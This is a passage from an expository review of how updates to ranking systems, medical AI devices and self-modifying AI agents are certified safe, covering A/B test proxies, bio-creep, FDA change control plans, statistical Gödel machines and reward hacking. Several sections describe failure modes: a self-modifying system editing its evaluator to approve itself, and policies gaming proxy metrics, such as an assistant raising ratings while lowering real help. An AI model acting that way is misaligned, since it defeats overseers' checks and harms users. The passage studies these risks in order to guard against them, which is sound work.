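| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | More activity after 1 month | Less activity after 2 years |
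| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after 1 year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | 0.5% less watch time after 3 weeks | More watch time after 3 months |

A trigger based on the early results would have kept the first change and reversed the other two. An assistant that earns better ratings by being agreeable looks much more like these cases than like a typical interface change. (OpenAI's A/B tests of a GPT-4o update in 2025 also looked favourable before the company withdrew it.)

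### How often two weeks predict two months

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the largest direct check, covering 1,098 test versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. For each version, it uses the first 14 days of a daily metric to predict that metric's average over 63 days, then compares the launch decision based on the prediction with the one based on the full 63 days. A version counts as worth launching if its effect is positive and statistically significant.

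Launch decisions based on the early prediction matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also qualified after 63 days, and none had a significantly negative measured effect at that point. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions that qualified after 63 days.

The three figures together imply that only about a tenth of the versions qualified for launch. A rule that launched nothing would therefore have agreed about 90% of the time, which makes the 95% less impressive. The 95% also covers only launch decisions. The paper reports that 86.5% of the early predictions were statistically insignificant, compared with 79% of the 63-day results, so the two can't have agreed on whether an effect was positive, negative or insignificant more than 92.5% of the time.

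Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that faster testing justifies missing some improvements. If tests detect 65% of improvements, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to gain as much, and two-week tests could free up far more capacity than that. This is a good argument for a company whose worst mistake is a slightly weaker recommendation. But the target was still short-term, and the first 14 days made up more than a fifth of it. The study can't show whether a change that looks good for two months does harm after a year.

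Netflix has also chosen metrics by how well they would have guided past decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compared launch rules by estimating, from 123 earlier tests, how much each would have raised the company's main long-term metric. Netflix adopted the new proxy that this comparison favoured.

Such a record is valid only for changes like those that produced it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. Training an assistant on its early ratings risks weakening their link with later outcomes in the same way. A rollback trigger depends on evidence about harmful changes, but the record has less of it, since teams usually stop an obviously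 bad experiment early and never learn its long-run effect.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. After a full rollout, the assistant's company could keep a small random group on the baseline for a year and continue comparing the two versions. This costs money and denies some users a version that may be better, but it keeps the baseline in working order and provides evidence for deciding on a late rollback. Facebook learned that removing its quality signals reduced activity, but only because it continued that experiment for two years.

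## Repeated updates to medical software

Once a candidate has survived its rollout, it becomes the baseline for the next update, so the next non-inferiority test measures any loss from a possibly lower level. With a margin of 0.02, ten successive updates can lose up to 0.20 in total, and a diagnostic program that began with an accuracy of 0.90 could end near 0.70. This can happen even if every certificate is correct, because an update that truly loses 0.019 passes nearly every time, given enough data.

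Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be almost as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because manufacturers can change it quickly and easily.

### Trades that add up to a loss

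One of Feng and colleagues' examples is ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist. It flagged 87% of patients with the condition (its sensitivity) and did not flag 89% of patients without it (its specificity). An update can raise one measure and lower the other, so they call an update acceptable if it loses no more than the margin on either measure and improves at least one.

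This rule permits sensible trade-offs, but a series of them can leave a device worse on both measures. In one simulation the margin was 0.05, and each proposed version was worse by 0.025 on one measure and better by 0.0125 on the other. If the measure that gets worse alternates with each update, every pair of updates lowers both by 0.0125. After ten updates both are down by 0.0625, which is more than the margin allows for a single update.

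### Which earlier version to test against

Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. One never updates the software and another approves every update, so neither needs testing. Two others run an ordinary test at the 5% level, one against the latest approved version and one against the original.

The remaining two policies test each proposal against all approved versions that are still relevant to the comparison. They start with the oldest and stop at the first failure, so they don't have to divide the error rate among the comparisons. One of them limits the number of bad approvals, meaning updates that are unacceptable compared with any version approved before them. In the simulations, the limit was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points. With one proposal a month, that allows about one bad approval every six years.

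The other policy limits a *ratio*, the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of benchmarks. It suits a manufacturer that can tolerate occasional drops in performance if the device improves on average. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer that delivers real improvements is allowed more bad approvals. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

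The table gives average results from 50 runs of two simulations. In the first, the proposals slowly got worse, as described above. In the second, they improved for 15 time points, then alternated between declining and improving every ten time points.

| Policy | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0 |
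| Approve everything | uninformative | 0.711 | 98 |
| Test against latest | 0.715 | 0.801 | 2.7 |
| Test against original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 42.4 |
| Limit number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 1.9 |
| Limit ratio of bad approvals | 0.777 | 0.799 | 1.9 |

Testing against the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation. The device went through about nine updates and lost 0.073 in sensitivity and 0.068 in specificity. Testing against the original prevented this but failed in the second simulation, where the device eventually improved so much that a new version could lose most of the gains and still pass. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.766, hardly better than the 0.762 from approving everything.

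The two stricter policies did well in both simulations because a new version had to compare well with the best earlier versions as well as the original. With only 50 runs, though, these simulations provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Good updates that arrive late

A strict policy takes longer to approve real improvements. If the policy that limits the number of bad approvals spreads its allowance of 0.2 evenly over the window, it tests each proposal at a significance level of about 0.013 instead of 0.05, so each proposal needs stronger evidence.

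Feng and colleagues measured the performance lost to strict approval policies in a simulation where the manufacturer kept retraining the same model on a growing set of patient records. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of at least 0.95, but average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.825 under the strict policies, 0.840 when testing against the latest version, and 0.922 when approving everything. The strict policies caught up because the manufacturer eventually proposed a version so much better that its improvement was easy to prove.

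In another simulation, every proposal was 4 percentage points better than the current version on both measures. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals accepted about three updates in 20 time points, compared with 18 for approving everything, and average sensitivity was 0.753 instead of 0.790. The ratio policy did slightly better, at 0.757, because its benchmarks earned it a larger allowance. (The paper's text reports a gap of 4% between the final versions under the ratio policy and under testing against the latest version. Its results table gives 0.802 for both.)

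If the window never ended, the policy would keep using up its allowance without regaining any of it, and would eventually be unable to approve anything. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

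All of this assumes a stable patient population. Feng and colleagues also simulated a setting in which the proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a device that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier methods control the error rate only if the data follow the same distribution over the whole period.

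### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new marketing submission before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. In December 2022, Congress added an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that this guidance covers all three of the FDA's main review routes and sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

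The plan has the same three parts in this edition as in its predecessor, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The 2024 edition describes them in detail:

| Part | What the manufacturer specifies in advance |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it, the expected performance, how often updates will come, whether software makes them automatically, and whether all devices get the same ones |
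| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and the combined effect of all of them |

A manufacturer can release a change without a new submission if the change appears in the authorised plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device's intended use must stay the same. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

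The manufacturer has to keep its test data separate from its training data. Under the protocol that the FDA recommends, if a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out, so the current version stays in use. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable after a corrupted data file, but every repeat gives a poor update another chance to pass.

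Releasing the change anyway would deviate from the plan and would probably require a new submission first. The FDA can respond to violations with measures such as seizure or an injunction. These consequences rest on the law, while the guidance contains only non-binding recommendations.

To address bio-creep, the 2024 edition recommends test protocols that compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This covers the failures that each comparison alone allowed in the simulations, but a device can still lose earlier gains. Suppose a device's accuracy improves from 0.70 to 0.80, then falls by 0.02 in each of six updates, to 0.68. Each update is no more than 0.02 below its predecessor or the original, so all six could pass with a margin of 0.02. Also testing against the best earlier version would stop the decline at 0.78. The manufacturer could add this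 comparison to its acceptance criteria or require each update to be an improvement.

The law contains another safeguard for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. A later version can serve as the comparison only after it has gone through its own submission. This prevents unreviewed updates to one product from lowering the standard for the next.

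### Requiring a proven improvement

If a gate accepts only improvements, successive updates have no permitted losses to accumulate. The device can then get worse only when the gate wrongly accepts an update, which happens often if the gate is lax. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studied the simplest version, which accepts any update that scores higher than the current model on validation data. Teams often use the same data to choose among many candidates, which adds selection error.

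To find out how often this goes wrong, Sunaryono set aside part of each dataset and used it only to check the accepted updates. An update that tied with the current model or did worse on this part counted as a *false improvement*. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20.0% of the updates accepted by the simple rule were false improvements.

The BRIDGE gate selects a candidate update and evaluates it on different data. The standard set-up uses 1,800 labelled records, divided into three parts, and 173 candidate configurations, which differ in their decision threshold and in how they combine several models. The gate picks the best candidate on two parts and scores it on the third, repeating this so that each part is used once for scoring. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least about 95% of the resamples. None of the updates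 it accepted on the clinical tasks was a false improvement. On three other collections of datasets and a set of synthetic tasks, the rate of false improvements fell from between 12.5% and 25.6% to between 0.5% and 1.7%.

For the clinical tasks, the score was *net benefit*, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the share of patients correctly identified:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p).

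TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and p is the risk at which a doctor would act. If p is 10%, each false positive subtracts one-ninth as much as a true positive adds. The required gain of 0.005 then equals five more true positives per 1,000 patients, after adjusting for any change in false positives.

Most of the simple rule's errors came from updates with small gains. Across all five collections, false improvements made up 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a validation gain of half a percentage point or less, but at most 4% of those with a gain above two points. Sunaryono noticed this pattern only after designing the study, so it is descriptive rather than a confirmed prediction. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from rejecting updates with tiny gains.

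The clinical result is less certain than the fall from 20% to zero suggests. The twelve tasks come from only six sources, and two US health surveys supply eight of the tasks. When the analysis treats each source as one unit, the confidence interval for the reduction includes zero. The evaluation used old records, so no doctor or patient relied on the updated models. *BRIDGE* is also a single-author preprint. Sunaryono pre-registered each plan internally by writing it down and recording a digital fingerprint of it before the run, but no outside registry holds a copy.

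The gate also has no formal guarantee for an individual update. After accepting an update, it selects a configuration again using all 1,800 records, so the deployed version may differ from the ones it tested. Sunaryono tested single updates from a fixed baseline, not a long series in which each accepted update becomes the next baseline.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Every method so far compares a device's output with a recorded answer, and in medicine that answer can be hard to obtain. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for early cancer that is checked against a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. Doctors may reach different diagnoses, and the test result may change what patients and doctors do.

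Some records measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had poorer access to it.

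The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Among patients at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the selected group, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised this share to 46.5%.

An update that predicted cost slightly better and selected much the same patients would pass a release gate based on cost. The gap between the proxy and the true objective would hardly change, so the update might well be no worse for health needs too. But the baseline was already biased, and the update would keep that bias. Testing Black and White patients separately would not reveal the problem, since the cost predictions were accurate for both groups.

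Such a gate could even block the repair. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients with different targets and looked at the 3% with the highest scores under each:

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

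The model trained to predict illness identified more illness but captured a smaller share of costs. If the gate measured the share of costs captured and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points, it would reject this model because its share was 4.4 points lower, and more data would make the rejection more certain.

Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with the program's manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of health and cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same original score, and the new score reduced this excess by 84%. A gate that used chronic conditions as its metric would have let this change through. The gate would still rely on a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care can look healthier than they are.

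## An error budget for a system that modifies itself

A gate that accepts only proven improvements permits no losses that could accumulate, but each test can still wrongly accept a candidate, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of tests. This problem is most pressing for a system that proposes its own changes, because it can produce candidates continuously and each accepted change influences its later proposals.

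In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very strict rule for such a system. His *Gödel machine* is a program that may rewrite itself only after formally proving that making the change is more useful than leaving its code as it is and continuing to search for other proofs. The proof may involve probabilities. In practice, it is hard to find a model of the world, and then a proof, that covers a change to something as complex as a neural network.

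*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. The test only has to show that the candidate beats the baseline on one stated metric. Unlike the proof, it doesn't compare what would follow from accepting or refusing the change. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and a September 2026 revision added experiments and reclassified some of the old ones.

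### The protocol

Each attempted change goes through five steps:

1. The system proposes candidates and may screen them on development data as often as it likes.
2. It picks one and freezes it, along with the baseline, the metric, the sampling rule and the test.
3. The gate gives the attempt a number k and reserves an error level αₖ for it, before anyone sees a result.
4. Both versions run on fresh data, and the gate applies the test.
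5. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the old baseline stays.

A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its error level, and a restart must not reset the attempt count to one. Otherwise, the system could retry until a poor candidate passed by chance.

The certificate covers only what the system froze for the test. Suppose the system lowers its learning rate (the size of the steps it takes in training), trains for a while and tests the resulting model. A pass certifies only that model. Certifying the lower learning rate as a rule for future training would require a comparison over many fresh training runs.

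Wu and colleagues also put the evaluator, the access to test data, the test itself and the record of spent error levels out of the system's reach, because a candidate that could edit any of these could approve itself. Unlike the Gödel machine, which was meant to be able to rewrite everything, the system can therefore modify itself only within a boundary that somebody else maintains.

### How an endless series can share one error rate

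With a total error budget δ, one valid choice of levels is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Call an acceptance wrong if the candidate is no better than the baseline on the metric. A valid test wrongly accepts the candidate in attempt k with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances, so

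P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ δ · [1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + …]
= δ · [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent, so the system can use everything it has learned so far to choose its next candidate. If the system never wrongly accepts a change, every accepted change raises the expected score, and rejecting a change leaves it unchanged. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score never falls, provided that the metric and the distribution of tasks stay the same.

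A constant 5% level would give no such guarantee over a long series. The price of the budget is that later candidates need stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues use the same sample-size formula as the release test for a single upgrade. For paired scores between 0 and 1, a true gain of 0.10 and 90% power (the chance of accepting a candidate that really is this much better), it gives:

| Test | Error level | Examples needed |
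|---|---|---|
| Single test | 0.05 | about 2,100 |
| Attempt 1 | 0.025 | about 2,400 |
| Attempt 10 | 0.00045 | about 3,700 |
| Attempt 100 | 0.000005 | about 5,000 |

The hundredth attempt has an error level ten thousand times stricter than a single test but needs only about 2.4 times as much data. A system can therefore stay within the error budget if it can collect more data for later attempts.

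Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics here are not new. With an unlimited window, the policy that Feng, Emerson and Simon designed for medical software also bounds the chance of ever approving a bad update. The main difference is that Wu and colleagues require each update to be a strict improvement, on a single score, over the version in use.

### Simulated series of updates

The first experiment used a program that calculates areas under curves by dividing them into intervals. The program could use any of seven interval counts, and its score was the share of 36 problems that it solved to within 0.001. Each of the 2,000 runs went through 40 proposals. Screening compared the current and proposed versions on eight randomly drawn problems. Under the stricter rules, candidates that did better in screening then went through further testing.

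| Rule | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test per update | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Full protocol | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full protocol needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. The plain test, which has no budget for the series as a whole, did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations than the full protocol. So the experiment supports confirming candidates on fresh data but gives no reason to prefer the shared budget. Screening alone accepted at least one harmful update in 76.5% of runs, but the average final score was less than two points lower, presumably because later updates repaired much of the harm. When Wu and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.0001, screening alone made no wrong acceptances, all three rules ended with the same score,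 and the full protocol still needed about three times as many evaluations as screening alone.

The budget made more difference in a second set of simulations, where proposals could be helpful, useless or harmful. Across four settings, the plain test wrongly accepted an update in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the full protocol. But nearly all the errors the budget prevented involved useless updates, which did not reduce performance. The plain test accepted a harmful update in at most one of 2,000 runs in each setting.

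The budget also blocked good updates. When the larger improvements were worth 0.25 each, the full protocol accepted 5.0 beneficial updates per run, compared with 5.4 for the plain test. When they were worth 0.10, it accepted 0.32, compared with 1.30 for the plain test, and its total gain per run was about three quarters lower, at 0.031 instead of 0.121.

To explain this, Wu and colleagues calculated the test's power for one candidate with a true gain of 0.10, where each observation is +1 or −1 and the gate can collect at most 512. The test accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but 4.6% of the time at the level reserved for the tenth attempt.

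Some of that weakness comes from the test, which is anytime-valid and bets a fixed 20% of its stake on each observation, slightly too much for a gain this small. But at the tenth attempt's level, no test limited to 512 observations could have a power above 14.6%. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six betting fractions, most of them smaller, and its power was only 1.7%. The gate needs more data, and the table above suggests that about 3,700 observations would be enough.

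If every attempt has the same cap on its data, the system will eventually stop improving. For observations like these, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected total number of acceptances is finite, even over an endless series of attempts. Their bound is far too large to predict when the last acceptance will come. Feng, Emerson and Simon reached a similar conclusion about medical updates. Using larger samples for later attempts can take the system outside the proof's conditions. Resetting the budget does too, but each reset adds another δ to the total risk.

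### One acceptance and one refusal on real images

Wu and colleagues also ran the protocol on ImageNet-100, a task in which a neural network sorts photographs into 100 categories. After initial training, the system made three copies of the network, trained each further with a different learning rate, and chose the copy that performed best on development data. It then drew 25,000 photographs at random from a separate pool and counted those that either the existing network or the chosen copy classified correctly, but not both. It repeated the process once, starting from whichever version was then in place.

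| Attempt | Error level | Gain on development data | Gain on fresh draws | Only candidate correct | Only baseline correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 11.7 points | 11.9 points | 3,941 | 954 | Commit |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.4 points | −0.02 points | 401 | 405 | Keep baseline |

On another 12,804 photographs not used in either decision, the first update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%. The refused candidate scored only 0.04 points above its baseline, so refusing it sacrificed almost no accuracy. A plain 5% test would also have refused it. The run shows that the procedure works from end to end with a real network, but two attempts are too few to show whether the error rate holds over a long series.

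Both attempts drew from the same pool of 49,968 photographs, so a photograph could appear in both. The test is still valid because each attempt draws a fresh random sample after the candidate is frozen, but it certifies accuracy only on that pool. Over many updates, a system that learns from the gate's decisions could overfit to the pool, which would raise its certified score without improving its accuracy on new photographs.

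In the revision, Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier results as certified, but keep them as exploratory observations. One was a 40-proposal run on ImageNet-100 that had adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. The change at round 21 had an estimated gain of 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, but if that estimate came from ten paired training runs, the allowance for sampling error would be about 0.94, more than the gain itself. Two other results, on the image task CIFAR-10 and a simulated moon landing, were labelled as updates the gate had accepted, although the lower bounds plotted beside them were negative. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 5.5 points fell to 1.5 points in a matched comparison. Positive estimates had been mistaken for certificates even in a paper about the difference between them, which is a good argument for having software outside the system enforce the rule.

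### Repairing failures without breaking successes

Many self-modifying systems rewrite only the language model's *harness*, which is the prompts, tools and code around it. They usually start from tasks that the current version failed, so a change can fix those failures but break things that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the repairs must be to outweigh the possible damage.

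Let Z be the share of tasks that the baseline fails, and L the improvement on those tasks, counted as a contribution to the overall average. Let d be the largest average change, up or down, that the gate allows on the tasks the baseline gets right. These retained tasks make up 1 − Z of the total, so the worst they can do is lower the average by (1 − Z) · d. Hence

Ĵ(candidate) − Ĵ(baseline) ≥ L − (1 − Z) · d,

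where Ĵ is the expected score per task, between 0 and 1. The candidate is certain to be better if L exceeds (1 − Z) · d. With a 30% failure rate and an allowed change of 0.10, L must exceed 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. In 1,000 tasks scored as success or failure, the candidate would have to repair more than 70 of the 300 failures to make up for the 70 successes it might lose.

The limit d applies to an average, so it protects small groups poorly. If a tenth of the retained tasks were in Portuguese, a candidate could fail all of them and change nothing else, and the average change would be only 0.10. Cai and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size, but estimating it takes more data.

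In practice the gate has only estimates of L, Z and the change on retained tasks. It subtracts an allowance for the error in each and accepts a candidate only if the remaining gain is positive. The error probabilities add up over a series of updates. If their total stays within a chosen budget, the guaranteed gains of the accepted updates accumulate with a probability of at least one minus that budget.

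### A performance ceiling

This rule eventually makes further progress impossible to certify. A system that already scores Ĵ can gain at most 1 − Ĵ, so L can't be larger than that. Since the rule requires L to exceed (1 − Z) · d, it can approve a candidate only while

Ĵ(baseline) < 1 − (1 − Z) · d,

and the allowances for estimation error lower this limit further. If each task simply succeeds or fails, Ĵ equals 1 − Z, and with d = 0.10 the ceiling is 1/1.1, or about 91%. At that point even a candidate that repaired every remaining failure and broke nothing would be refused.

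The ceiling exists because the rule subtracts a penalty for the full change each candidate was allowed to make. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that subtracts only the candidate's measured loss on retained tasks. This rule can approve improvements above the old ceiling, but it needs much more evidence as the remaining gap u = 1 − Ĵ shrinks. They prove that, in the worst case, any reliable test needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/u. In the design they prove sufficient, the number of tasks and the number of repeated runs per task both grow roughly with 1/u², so halving the gap multiplies the total number of runs by about sixteen.

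Weak evidence can limit a system's improvement long before the system reaches any ceiling. Cai and colleagues had a language model generate 288 changes to a harness for data-science programming problems. On a separate set of audit tasks, about a third of the changes appeared to meet the targets of a contribution of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and a change of at most 0.50 on retained ones. The gate accepted two of the changes, using 48 validation tasks for each comparison.

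The gate rejected one candidate with an estimated contribution of 0.146 because the lower bound was only 0.038. Further runs showed with 95% confidence that the candidate's overall gain on the audit tasks was at least 0.056, so the gate had rejected a real improvement. The targets were still lenient, because by the inequality above, meeting them guarantees an overall gain only if the baseline fails more than 90% of its tasks.

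### Limiting what the system can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, restrict the candidates instead of dividing an error budget among attempts. They measure the capacity of a family of prediction rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a system separates points on a line with a polynomial and may raise its degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree d can reproduce any yes/no labelling of d + 1 points, so with no cap on d the system can always match its data perfectly, even if the labels are random.

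Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its general guarantee of learning from finite data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything it could become. Their gate therefore accepts a candidate only if it belongs to a family of limited capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data, and its improvement on those data exceeds the possible estimation error by a margin τ.

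Because the allowance for error covers the whole family at once, the system can reuse the same validation data for any number of attempts. The margin also limits the number of accepted changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes. As in the protocol of Wu and colleagues, the system must not be able to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues note that a second gate guarding the first would need protection too, and they don't claim to solve this regress.

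Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds the statistical Gödel machine into a larger architecture called SEA. SEA keeps the language model frozen and lets the system change its harness and a small component that selects written strategy instructions. Its error levels sum to the total budget even though the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance. Sengupta found that a similar, simpler formula for these levels would exceed the budget by 69%.

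SEA's gate for harness changes accepts a candidate if the lower bound on its gain is above a small negative tolerance. It can therefore let through small losses, which can accumulate as they do in medical software. Sengupta also leaves open whether the combined system is safe, because each change affects the data the gate uses to judge the next one. In tests on 52 software repair tasks, SEA's other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, each in a single run. Those tests ran with this gate switched off because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about its error rate.

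### The metric behind the budget

All these guarantees apply to a chosen score. Cai and colleagues extend theirs to the true objective using the worst-case bound from the opening section. Because each task counts as a single step, a certified gain in the score, minus 2ε, is also a certified gain in the true objective, where ε is the largest possible error in the score.

For a series of updates under one fixed metric, the company subtracts 2ε only once, because it compares only the first and last versions. With ε = 0.05, a certified rise from 0.70 to 0.85 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.05, even if no single update raised the score enough to guarantee an improvement. But the limit ε has to hold for every output any later version might produce, including versions the system found by searching for higher scores.

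Without such a limit, a system can get worse while staying within its error budget. With enough data, the full protocol would almost certainly commit the assistant's candidate from the opening section, which raised ratings but lowered real help. This would be a correct acceptance under the protocol's own definition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for error levels cannot repair a misspecified objective.

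## Optimising a proxy while staying close to the baseline

A release gate checks a candidate after training. A company can also make training itself more cautious by rewarding a high proxy score and penalising distance from the baseline. Researchers first used such limits on distance for a problem unrelated to proxies.

### Small steps under the right reward

A new policy takes different actions, and those actions lead it into different situations. The baseline's records can show which actions would have been better in the situations the baseline meets, but they contain little about situations that only the new policy would reach. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, separates the two effects with a formula from Kakade and Langford (2002):

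J(π) = J(π_b) + Σₛ d_b(s) · A(s, π) + Σₛ [d_π(s) − d_b(s)] · A(s, π).

Here π_b is the baseline, and d_b(s) and d_π(s) are the expected numbers of visits to state s under π_b and π. The *advantage* A(s, π) is the gain from letting π choose one action in state s and returning to the baseline afterwards. An algorithm can estimate the first sum from the baseline's records. If it ignores the second sum, it may pick a policy that looks better but is worse.

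Staying close to the baseline keeps the second sum small. Suppose that at each of H replies the assistant follows a new policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise. The advantage is then proportional to α, and the shift in visits is at most roughly proportional to α, so the second sum grows only with α²:

gain ≥ α · U − α² · H(H − 1) · M.

U is the new policy's advantage summed over a baseline conversation, and M is the largest absolute advantage any single action can have. With H = 10, U = 2 and M = 1, the right-hand side is 2α − 90α², so the bound guarantees improvement only for small steps, with α below 1/45. The largest guaranteed gain is 0.011 points, at α = 1/90.

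*Trust-region* methods, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015), maximise the first sum while capping the distance between the old and new action probabilities. The user normally picks the cap. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, instead adjust the step size and the number of trials per step, so that with high probability no new policy performs worse than the one before it. They assume that any damage is "entirely encoded in the scalar reward signal".

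*Success conditioning*, a simple training method, can reduce real help when that assumption fails. The company keeps the replies that users marked as helpful and trains the assistant to imitate them. Russo proves that perfect imitation never lowers the success rate, which here is the share of replies marked helpful. In the earlier example with two actions, imitation raises that share from 0.560 to 0.586 and the share of clarifying questions from 20% to 29%. But the questions really help less often than direct answers, so real help falls from 0.490 to 0.486.

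### Almost every proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies are safe to optimise without limiting how far the policy moves from the baseline. They call a proxy *unhackable* if switching policies can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If policies may randomise freely, the only unhackable proxies are those equivalent to the true reward and useless ones that score every policy the same. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call this requirement clearly too restrictive.

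Even a proxy that ranks every action correctly can fail it. Suppose an assistant has three possible replies:

| Reply | Rating | Real help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

A version that gives the poor reply 45% of the time and the good reply 55% scores 0.55 on both rating and real help. A version that always gives the fair reply scores 0.6 on rating but 0.5 on real help. Switching from the first to the second raises the ratings and leaves users worse off.

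A return is an average of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the ratings are not a rescaled version of real help, some change in those weights raises the average rating while lowering the average real help. A useful guarantee therefore needs conditions on both the proxy and the policies the company may choose.

### Correlation under the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in the behaviour they have in mind. One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. When people drive normally, a higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy optimised for average speed stopped its car permanently on the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the drivers stuck behind that car never arrived.

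To make this precise, they use the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which is the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}].

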